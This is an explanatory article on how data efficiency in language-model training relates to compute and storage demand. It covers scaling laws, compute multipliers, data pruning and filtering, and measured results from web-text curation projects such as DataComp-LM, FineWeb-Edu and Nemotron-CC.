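# How data efficiency in training affects compute and storage demand for AI

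## What data efficiency means and how it differs from compute efficiency

Data efficiency is the performance a machine-learning model reaches for a given amount of training data, and compute efficiency is the performance it reaches for a given amount of calculation. The two often rise together, since a model that needs half as much text to learn the same thing can usually be trained with half the calculation. But sometimes a method improves one and worsens the other. A developer who knows only that a method makes training "more efficient" can therefore tell very little about how many chips or disks they will need.

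### Tokens, parameters and the cost of a training run

A language model learns by predicting each token in a text from the ones before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that change slightly after every batch of predictions. Each adjustment is a training step, and one full run through the training set is a pass, or epoch. Developers of large language models have mostly made about one pass, because the web supplied more text than they had the compute to process.

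The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model a simple rule gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As a token moves through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also ignores attention, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute. Some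 models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters.

For example, in *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares ways of filtering web text, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. The training compute was 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (2.6 × 10^12), or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speed they list for shorter runs of the same model, this would take a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, about 69,000 hours. *ÜberWeb* uses the same rule to calculate 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, an open model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens.

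A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The most common form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even with perfect training, a model with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, which takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. E is the loss that would remain even without these limits, because language itself is unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

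One penalty shrinks only as the model grows and the other only as the data grows, so every compute budget has a best split between model size and data. The Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow about equally, so with 100 times the compute, the model should be ten times larger and train on ten times as many tokens. To test this, Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

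Data efficiency and compute efficiency can favour different model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss on fewer tokens, so a developer short of text should favour a larger model. But each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more tokens, made better use of the same compute, although it was less data-efficient in this sense.

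### A definition, and when it implies a compute saving

The following sections use the definition of data efficiency from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d. The paper assumes that f always rises with d, with diminishing returns beyond some point. An improvement in data efficiency changes f(d) to f(a·d), where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, a system trained on one trillion tokens reaches the performance that previously required two trillion.

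They also model data efficiency as a fixed extra stock of data for everyone, f(d + c). This version suits transfer learning, where a model reuses what it learned on another task. A fixed stock helps a lot when the dataset is small and very little when it is huge, whereas multiplying the data by a factor helps at every size. In both versions, actors with little data can reach performance they couldn't reach before (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance from the data they have (the performance effect).

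Tucker and colleagues explicitly leave out of their analysis how much computation methods need. They mention robots as a case where this matters. Some methods need very little experience with a real robot because they rely on large amounts of simulated experience, so they are data-efficient in the real world but require a lot of computation.

With a included, the data term in the scaling law becomes B/(aD)^β, so a run on D tokens reaches the loss that used to take aD tokens. Training compute falls from 6N·aD operations to 6ND, a factor of a. The saving is the same if the developer then picks a new model size to suit the better data, because the problem is equivalent to the old one with a compute budget a times larger. So data efficiency and compute efficiency improve by the same factor if better data acts purely as a multiplier on D and the model sees each example once, but neither condition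 is safe to assume.

### Fewer examples, fewer steps, fewer bytes

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that D in the Chinchilla formula stands for both the number of distinct examples available and the number of examples the model sees, counting repeats. The paper keeps D for the first and uses T for the second, so T/D is the number of passes through the data. Because compute depends on T, a method that reduces D but leaves T unchanged saves no training compute, though it may still be valuable to a hospital that pays experts to label each scan.

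Training data can also be measured in stored bytes. In *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression*, Mentzer and Montanari (2024) fitted a law for image models in which the error falls with the number of images and, separately, with the bytes used per image. Multiplying these two quantities gives the total storage. "Data efficiency" can thus mean that training needs fewer distinct examples, fewer training steps (each step handles one batch, so the number of steps rises with T) or fewer stored bytes.

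Li and colleagues filtered a pool of 240 trillion raw web tokens and ended with a training set of 4.1 trillion, including some code and mathematics from other sources. Their 2.6-trillion-token run made less than one pass over this set. With hardly any repetition, T and D are nearly equal, so training on fewer unique tokens also reduces compute. An earlier model of the same size, trained on only 280 billion filtered tokens, scored 50.8% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 45.8% after 2 trillion tokens and about seven times as much compute. Storage demand doesn't fall in the same way, because filtering requires storing or streaming the pool, which for the 280-billion-token run held 15.7 trillion tokens, or about 57 for every token the model trained on.

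In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They made 8 to 16 passes over the data, used much stronger regularization (a restraint on the parameters that keeps a model from memorizing its training set), enlarged the model, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the loss their method approaches as the models grow in size and number, a limit that no actual run reached. Their largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained for 8 passes. By the 6ND rule, with repeats counted, that takes over a thousand times the compute of the 10-million-parameter model that the Chinchilla proportions would pair with 200 million tokens.

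The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, faced the same trade-off. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the winning entries tended to make many passes over the data and that scores rose with training FLOP, which left it unclear how much of the improvement came from clever design. The organizers responded by limiting T as well as D. The rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) call for results after at most 100 million words of training in the smallest track and a billion in the others, counting repeats. These limits allow about ten passes over the standard corpora.

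Compressing training images saves a lot of storage but little training time. *SeiT* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2023) tests this on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs that takes up 140 GB. A model trained on the full files classifies 81.8% of test images correctly. Stronger JPEG compression reduces the files to 34 GB and accuracy to 81.1%. The paper's own method replaces each photograph with a short sequence of codes, which reduces the dataset to 1.36 GB and accuracy to 74.0%. The number of images and the number of training passes are the same in all three cases. The codes take up 99% less storage than the original files, but one pass over them takes only 8% less time (5 minutes 12 seconds, against 5 minutes 40 seconds).

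Using storage more efficiently can increase training compute. According to the law that Mentzer and Montanari fitted, the best way to use about 48 MB for photographs of food is to store some 6,800 heavily compressed images, whereas only about 1,100 would fit in the original format. The compressed set gives lower error, but each training pass processes about six times as many images.

### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

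The compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) expresses it as the compute the baseline would need to reach the new method's loss, divided by the compute the new method used.

To measure the multiplier, researchers train both the baseline and the improved version with several amounts of compute, plot loss against compute on a logarithmic scale, and join each version's points into a curve. From a point on the improved curve, they move horizontally to the baseline curve and read off the compute there. If the improved run took 10^21 FLOP and the baseline curve reaches the same loss at 3 × 10^21, the multiplier is 3. The vertical gap between the curves is the reduction in loss at the same compute. *LeRoPE*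 (2026), a paper on how models represent word order, notes that straight lines between widely spaced points overstate the multiplier because the true curve lies below them.

Many published savings are calculated without curves. The comparison with Llama 2, for example, is between two models from different developers with different training recipes, so the factor of seven cannot be attributed entirely to the data.

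Any efficiency multiplier depends on the baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) retested ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Earlier work had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the usual optimizer, but much of that advantage disappeared when Wen and Hall tuned the usual one properly. Gains from better data also depend on the baseline. In tests by Li and colleagues, models trained on text that passed their best filter scored an average of 6.8 points higher across 22 tasks than models trained on C4, an older web corpus, but only 4.1 points higher than models trained on RefinedWeb, a better one.

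The multiplier also depends on the benchmark. The model that beat Llama 2 on MMLU with a seventh of the compute roughly tied with it on those 22 tasks (48.9 against 49.2) and lost on the full set of 53 (31.8 against 34.1). A filter reflects a judgment about what is worth learning. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that matches the MMLU score of a rival dataset with almost ten times fewer tokens. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu did better than the filtered set from DataComp-LM on school-type exams but worse on two tests of common sense.

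Finally, the multiplier can depend on scale, so one measured in a small experiment is weak evidence about a large run. Bryant and Liu note that a change in the training data can alter any of the fitted constants, including the exponents, and then the horizontal gap between the two curves widens or narrows as budgets grow. One number would be enough only if better data were a pure factor a, which would keep the gap the same everywhere. Other kinds of improvement have shown both patterns. Wen and Hall saw the advantage of the best optimizers fall from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites experiments in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending that line to 10^23 FLOP would give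 a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10^18.

### Why chip rules depend on the answer

Two kinds of regulation use compute as a proxy for capability. Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries, as the United States did with China in October 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives the reasoning: companies with more chips can run more experiments and deploy their models faster, and the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Compute thresholds impose a legal duty, such as testing or reporting a model, when its training compute exceeds a set amount. Export controls hold a country back only if a capable model takes more chips than its developers can otherwise get, and a threshold covers a dangerous model only if training it takes more FLOP than the threshold.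 A compute multiplier of 10 would reduce the 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP run described above to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP with the same performance.

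## Why better data can reduce the compute a model needs

A language model learns very little from most of its training text. After millions of recipes, one more recipe for banana bread adds almost nothing, yet training on each of its tokens still takes 6N operations. If developers can leave such text out, or replace it with text the model learns more from, the model reaches the same performance with fewer tokens and therefore less training compute.

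### Redundancy

In many experiments, a model's error falls as a power law, in proportion to D^−ν, where D is the amount of training data and ν is usually well below 1. Every tenfold increase in data then cuts the error by the same fraction. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites an exponent of 0.095 for a large language model. Ten times the data reduces that model's loss by only about a fifth, and halving the loss would take almost 1,500 times the data if the trend continued that far.

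Sorscher and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. A random new example mostly repeats information from earlier ones, so each one adds less new information as the dataset grows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* after analysing more than 400 models. They found that progress slows on dense datasets, where many texts resemble one another, though they also attribute the slowdown to poor splits of compute between model size and data.

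### Keeping the examples that teach the most

If random selection makes progress slow, careful selection might speed it up. Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for the perceptron, a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. A perceptron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the total. Its weights define a boundary between the inputs that produce a yes and those that produce a no.

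In the model, a "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels a large set of random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's boundary from the labeled examples. The student's error is the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180 degrees. When the examples are chosen at random, the error follows a power law with an exponent of 1, so halving the error takes twice the data.

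Pruning the dataset starts with briefly training a "probe" student and measuring how far each example lies from the probe's boundary. The closer an example is to the boundary, the harder it is. A new student is then trained from scratch on only the hardest fraction f of the examples.

If the fraction of examples kept, f, stays fixed, the error at first falls exponentially as the dataset grows, but then returns to the old power law. Lowering f as the pool grows makes the gain last. Each kept example then continues to supply a useful amount of information (about 1.4 bits in the limit), and the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. If 1,000 more examples halve the error, roughly another 1,000 halve it again. This rate applies only to the examples the student trains on. The pool has to grow faster than the training set because f keeps shrinking.

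Keeping the hard examples is best only when data are abundant. A model trained on few examples does better with easy ones because they show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, while hard ones refine its position. For a perceptron, keeping the hardest part of a small dataset gives worse results than keeping a random part.

The exponential gain also depends on an accurate ranking. If the probe's boundary is tilted away from the teacher's, the examples it ranks as hard may give the student little information about the teacher. With a tilt of 10 degrees, where the probe mislabels under 6% of inputs, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. With a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Beyond these limits, the error follows a power law again.

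### What happened with real images

Sorscher and colleagues then trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on pruned versions of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best strategy changed from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones as the starting dataset grew, as in the perceptron. On all three datasets, pruning larger starting sets more heavily made the error fall faster than a power law. On SVHN, this worked when the images were ranked by networks trained for 40 passes but not by networks trained for 4, as the theory of imperfect rankings predicts.

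The gain on ImageNet was modest. A model trained on the whole dataset had the right label among its top five guesses for 90.8% of test images. When the researchers kept the hardest 80% of images by their best ranking, accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 89.9% for a random 80%. At 60%, it fell to 89.0%, compared with 88.2% for a random selection. They could therefore discard about a fifth of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy, which is far short of exponential savings. They point out that people had already curated ImageNet by hand, which leaves less to discard. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly at this scale, and the best one needed an enormous amount of computation. They devised a method that needs less, which groups similar images without using labels and treats those far from any group's centre as hard. It did almost as well as the best method when 80% of the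 images were kept. Every method removed far more images from some classes than from others, so the researchers had to keep a minimum number from each class.

Smaller datasets saved compute in only some of these experiments. In the ImageNet runs that beat the power law, every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, so pruning saved no compute. In a separate test, the researchers trained on 80% of the images for the usual number of passes, which cut compute by a fifth and gave 90.2% accuracy. Adding passes until the model had taken 88% of the original steps raised accuracy to 90.5%, and further steps made no clear difference. The true compute multiplier for ImageNet was therefore between about 1.1 and 1.25.

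*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to data with wrong labels, comparing small and large datasets, each with good and bad labels. Pruning to the hard examples gave a lower error than training on everything in only one of the four cases, the large dataset with good labels. The popular summary of the 2022 result, that a small set of hard examples beats a big dataset, therefore holds only in that case. This does not rule out pruning in the other cases, since a developer short of compute may accept a slightly higher error for a run that uses much less of it.

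### How much compute a better token saves

Under the Chinchilla formula, if curation makes D tokens as useful as a·D of the original ones, the compute needed to reach a given loss is divided by a. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, call a·D the number of "effective training tokens". The best model size for that loss does not change, because the compute needed falls by the same factor for every combination of model size and effective tokens that reaches it.

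For a numerical example, take the re-estimated Chinchilla constants that Chang and colleagues quote: A = 482, B = 2,085, E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With the original data, the cheapest way to reach a loss of 2.17 is to train 7 billion parameters on 144 billion tokens. With a = 3:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 7 billion | 144 billion | 6.1 × 10^21 | 2.17 |
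| Curated data, same loss | 7 billion | 48 billion | 2.0 × 10^21 | 2.17 |
| Curated data, same compute | 12.3 billion | 82 billion | 6.1 × 10^21 | 2.11 |

In the last row, the developer uses the saving to get a better model. Tripling the value of every token lowers the loss by only 0.06, because the curve is so flat. For the same reason, a small improvement in loss from better data can replace a lot of compute.

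This calculation leaves out the cost of curation and assumes that a is the same at every scale, which later sections discuss. Measuring a is also difficult. Chang and colleagues estimated it from how well a text compresses and how easily another language model predicts it, using more than 200 training runs. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' accuracy, but they measured this on the same runs they had used to fit the formula. The fitted formula gives less diverse text a higher value, which seems to contradict the argument from redundancy. This is possibly because they had selected some of their text to resemble the tests, so low diversity may partly be a sign of relevance.

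### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a measure of quality, Q, to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean, representative data and moves towards 0 as the data become more corrupted or repetitive. The exponent γ describes how strongly Q affects the loss. The paper proposes two ways to estimate Q. The simpler is to subtract the corrupted share from 1, so a dataset with 10% corrupted text has a Q of 0.9. The more general is to add up a dataset's defects, such as noise, repetition and gaps in coverage, into a deficiency score Δ, and set Q = e^−Δ. This covers more aspects of data quality, but it requires deciding how much each defect counts.

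Their experiments use the simpler estimate on artificially damaged data. For language modelling, they trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text, after replacing half the tokens in some documents with random ones. For English-to-German translation, they used 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs and blanked out half the tokens in the damaged pairs. The damaged share ranged from none to half, so Q ranged from 1 to 0.5. With seven quality levels, three dataset sizes and three repetitions, each task took 63 runs. The fitted exponents were β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for language modelling, and β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation.

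Rewriting D^β Q^γ as (D × Q^(γ/β))^β shows how Q affects compute. The bracketed term is the number of effective tokens, so doubling Q multiplies the value of each token by 2^(γ/β). For language modelling, γ/β is 1.01, so cleaning up a half-corrupted dataset (raising Q from 0.5 to 1) gives a = 2.0. The same model then needs half as many tokens and half the compute. For translation, γ/β is 0.69 and a is 1.6.

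Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from γ being below 1 that models are robust to moderate corruption, but this seems too generous for language modelling. The number of tokens needed depends on γ/β, which is almost exactly 1, so a dataset with half its documents damaged was about as useful as a clean one half its size, and the damaged documents taught the model practically nothing. In the translation task, a damaged sentence pair was about a quarter as useful as a clean one.

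The factor of 2 is uncertain. At 10 billion tokens, damaging half the documents raised the measured loss by 0.087, while the fitted formula gives only 0.050, so cleaning may help more on large datasets than the formula implies. The experiments also used only one model size per task, so it is unclear whether larger models would save the same amount. Real web pages are also rarely bad in the same way as randomly scrambled text.

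### Four ways to raise the value of a token

Curation can remove noise, remove duplicates, match the data to a task, or pack more information into each token.

Noise wastes compute and can also mislead the model. If a quarter of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, learning theory implies that the dataset is only as useful as a clean one a quarter of its size ((1 − 2 × 0.25)^2 = 0.25), because wrong labels cancel out right ones. For web text, developers commonly train a small classifier to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary pages, then keep the pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered this way. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the trusted text.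 The classifier scores a page by how much more likely it is to appear in the trusted collection than on the ordinary web, so a page can score well largely by being unlike typical web text. The filter helps mainly by removing ordinary pages, rather than by finding pages that resemble the trusted collection.

Deleting exact duplicates, even of excellent text, reduces the number of tokens a model processes without losing any distinct example. Near-duplicates are harder to find. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) represent each document's meaning as a vector and choose documents whose vectors point in directions that the text already selected hardly covers. They kept 40% of an already deduplicated pool and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. These models averaged 48.9%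 on seven tests, compared with 47.7% for models trained on randomly chosen text. This small gain suggests that ordinary deduplication had already removed much of the redundancy.

Choosing training text that resembles the target tasks can reduce the compute a model needs, even when the text left out is neither noisy nor repetitive. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks and keeps the top 10%. On ten common benchmarks, models trained on text from the DataComp-LM filter needed 1.8 to 2.5 times as much compute as models trained on this selection, depending on the pool of web pages. Much of this gain comes from specialization. On 39 other tasks, the models trained on the matched text scored 44.2%, while those trained on the DataComp-LM text scored 46.3%.

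Rewriting is meant to make each document more useful without changing the number of documents. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compares two uses of a large language model on Python code. Having the model grade each piece of code and discarding the poor ones raised scores on a programming test by less than one point over a simple automatic check. Having it rewrite the code to be clearer and more correct raised scores much more and took 1.22 times as much compute as grading. However, the stronger model that rewrites the code also adds its own knowledge, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from denser text.

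### Better for which test?

Apart from noise and exact copies, whether a text is worth keeping depends on what the model is for. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results on the AIME, a mathematics competition, for versions of one language model trained on worked solutions. A version trained on 1,000 carefully chosen problems solved 56.7% of the 2024 questions, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 solved 53.3%. On the hardest questions, a version trained on 1,000 examples solved 28.4%, and one trained on a million solved 64.9%. The small dataset was enough to bring out skills the model already had, but not to teach it new ones.

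The conflict is clearest with code. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, models trained on unfiltered web text averaged 56.0% on the ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Selecting pages that resemble the question-and-answer text behind the DataComp-LM filter raised the average to 60.2%, while selecting pages that resemble GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lowered it to 52.3%. Ma and colleagues found the reverse problem when they tested models on code. The DataComp-LM filter had discarded so much code-related text that models trained on the rest did worse than models trained on text chosen only for its diversity. A filter that saves compute on a general chatbot could therefore increase the compute needed for a coding assistant.

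## Measured savings in language models

The cleanest measurements of how data quality affects model performance come from DataComp-LM, an open contest designed by Li and colleagues. Contestants build a training set, train a standard model on it with a fixed recipe, and test the model on 53 tasks. Because they may change only the data, differences in training recipe don't distort the comparison. The contest has five scales. The smallest uses a model with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens, which takes 26 hours on a single H100 chip. The largest uses a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, which takes 7,300 H100 hours. The organizers ran 416 baseline experiments.

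### How the filter works

The raw material is everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected before 2023. This comes to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, and fills 370 terabytes even when compressed. Li and colleagues turned it into a training set in four steps:

1. They extracted the main text from each page's HTML code and left out menus and other clutter. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made text, but models trained on that text averaged only 20.7 on a core set of 22 tasks, compared with 24.1 for the new extraction. On this scale, random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.
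2. They applied hand-written rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, to remove spam and other obvious junk.
3. They removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text seen so far that catches documents and paragraphs repeating earlier ones.
4. They scored every remaining document with a classifier and kept the top 10%, which left 3.8 trillion tokens.

The classifier, fastText, is a very simple model that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. It beat all six alternatives in a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models. Models trained on its selection scored 30.2 on the core tasks, compared with 27.5 for text that had no quality filter. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages most likely to attract links gave 26.1, which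 is worse than using no quality filter.

The choice of good examples for training the classifier made a bigger difference than the choice of filtering method. Li and colleagues got their best results with instructions paired with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting text scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples and 36.9 for plain RefinedWeb, which uses no such classifier. Adding hand-picked sources (Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers) to the filtered text lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same mixture improved weaker corpora.

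Some of this gain probably comes from the specialization described in the previous section, but leaked test questions don't seem to explain it. When Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions they could find in the training data, the model's MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### What small runs can predict

Few researchers could afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model for every data filter they want to try. To see whether smaller models would do, Li and colleagues compared the scores of ten curation methods at smaller scales with their scores in 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.838 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. Training a 412-million-parameter model takes 0.7% of the chip time needed for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so researchers can use the smaller runs to discard weak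 methods early.

The correlations come from only ten methods, though, and they concern the ranking of datasets, not the size of the differences between them. A developer can therefore use small runs to choose a filter, but not to forecast how many chips it will save in a large run.

### The comparison with Llama 3

The best-known DataComp-LM result comes from a run outside the contest's fixed recipe. The 2.6-trillion-token model described earlier scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Their average scores across all 53 tasks were 45.4 and 46.3, respectively.

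The 6.6 figure is an unreliable estimate of the compute multiplier from good filtering. Llama 3 was still slightly ahead on both measures, and the last point or two can take a lot of compute near the flat end of a scaling curve. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheap to run afterwards. A model that stops training much earlier will look efficient by comparison even if its data is ordinary.

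Steps other than filtering also improved the DataComp-LM model. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics datasets, finished training on a mixture that was 30% mathematics, averaged two versions of the model from that final phase, and then trained the result further to handle longer documents. Meta used its own recipe and has not published its data. The factor of 6.6 reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

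Comparisons within the fixed recipe give a smaller but much more trustworthy number. Li and colleagues trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on their own data and on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages:

| Training data | Tokens | MMLU | 22 core tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 276 billion | 37.3 | 41.9 | 24.5 |
| DataComp-LM | 138 billion | 38.3 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
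| DataComp-LM | 276 billion | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |

The DataComp-LM model did better than the FineWeb-Edu model on all three measures with half the tokens. Since only the data differed, the multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is more than 2 at this size. Doubling the tokens raised the DataComp-LM model's MMLU score by 12.5 points but its core score by less than 5, because models of this size only begin to do well on MMLU between those two token counts.

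### FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC

FineWeb-Edu, released in the same year as DataComp-LM, uses a different measure of quality, which is how useful a page is for teaching at primary and middle-school level. Its developers had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, grade 460,000 web pages on this measure from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and kept every page that scored 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In the MMLU comparison from *The FineWeb Datasets* mentioned earlier, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 33.6% after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but needed about 300 billion tokens of a rival corpus, Matrix, to reach the same score. That gives a multiplier of about 8, but only on one benchmark and at a score not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicted ordinary web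 text less accurately than one trained on the unfiltered version.

The FineWeb project also found that removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. Its 96 snapshots of the web overlap heavily, so the team first removed duplicates across all of them. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and hardly improved the models. The team then trained one model on the text it had kept from an old snapshot and another on the text it had deleted, and the deleted text gave the better model. The kept text was full of adverts and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave better models.

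Both FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM discard about 90% of their text, and most of what remains is near-duplicates. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia tried to keep more good text by scoring each page with three classifiers and using the highest score. This makes sense because classifiers disagree a lot. In one snapshot, the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers agreed on only 10% of the documents that at least one rated high quality.

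A language model with 12 billion parameters rewrote the best and worst pages. It turned poor pages into clean prose in the style of Wikipedia, and good pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. The full corpus has 4.4 trillion tokens of real text and 1.9 trillion of rewritten text. A high-quality subset has 1.1 trillion tokens, almost half of them from rewritten text.

Su and colleagues compared corpora by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. In every run, 73% of the tokens came from the corpus being tested and the rest from a fixed set of other sources. The average scores on ten tasks were 60.1 for the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.0 for DataComp-LM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The full Nemotron-CC corpus scored 57.8, so most of the high-quality part's lead over DataComp-LM at this number of tokens comes from selecting the data.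 The full corpus's larger size is meant to help in longer runs.

These are differences in score at equal compute, and Su and colleagues don't convert them into a multiplier. A gap of three points could still correspond to a large difference in compute. A model they trained for 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, averaged 64.7, only 4.6 points more than the trillion-token model.

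Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites the same three scores and compares them with a training run of his own. He trained a standard 8-billion-parameter model on the same high-quality data for the same trillion tokens, but tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). His model scored about 62.6, which is 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's. Different training choices raised the average almost as much as switching from DataComp-LM to Nemotron-CC did. The ranking of the three corpora can still be right, because Nvidia used the same settings for all of them. But anyone who compares models from different laboratories could easily mistake the effect of better tuning for the effect of better data.

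His model also came close to Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 63.2 in his tests after training on about 15 times as many tokens. This result has the same weaknesses as the DataComp-LM headline result, though it looks even more impressive. The synthetic part of the high-quality data also consists of question-and-answer pairs, the format of most of the tests.

### CuraWeb and the trouble with averages

By 2026, researchers were trying to improve the filters themselves. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering by a single quality score favours one kind of writing and discards specialized knowledge. For example, a common rule meant to catch garbled text deletes pages with too few alphabetic characters, but it also removes pages full of mathematical formulas.

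The team, from the Chinese company Meituan, trained a small model to grade each page on nine qualities, such as coherence and reasoning, and to sort it by topic. They loosened the rules that hurt technical text and exempted mathematics, science and code from them. After ordinary deduplication, they removed another 19% of documents by finding pages that mean the same thing in different words, including templated pages such as the same salary calculator repeated for every American state. They then sampled pages for both quality and variety, which produced a corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

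Researchers compared CuraWeb with other datasets by training 3-billion-parameter models, identical except for the data, on 200 billion tokens. The CuraWeb model averaged 48.1 on ten tasks, compared with 46.3 for DataComp-LM, 45.7 for Nemotron-CC and 44.3 for FineWeb-Edu. After a trillion tokens, CuraWeb led DataComp-LM by 1.95 points, about the same as its 1.82-point lead at 200 billion, so there is no sign that the benefit fades with longer training. The paper does not report a compute multiplier.

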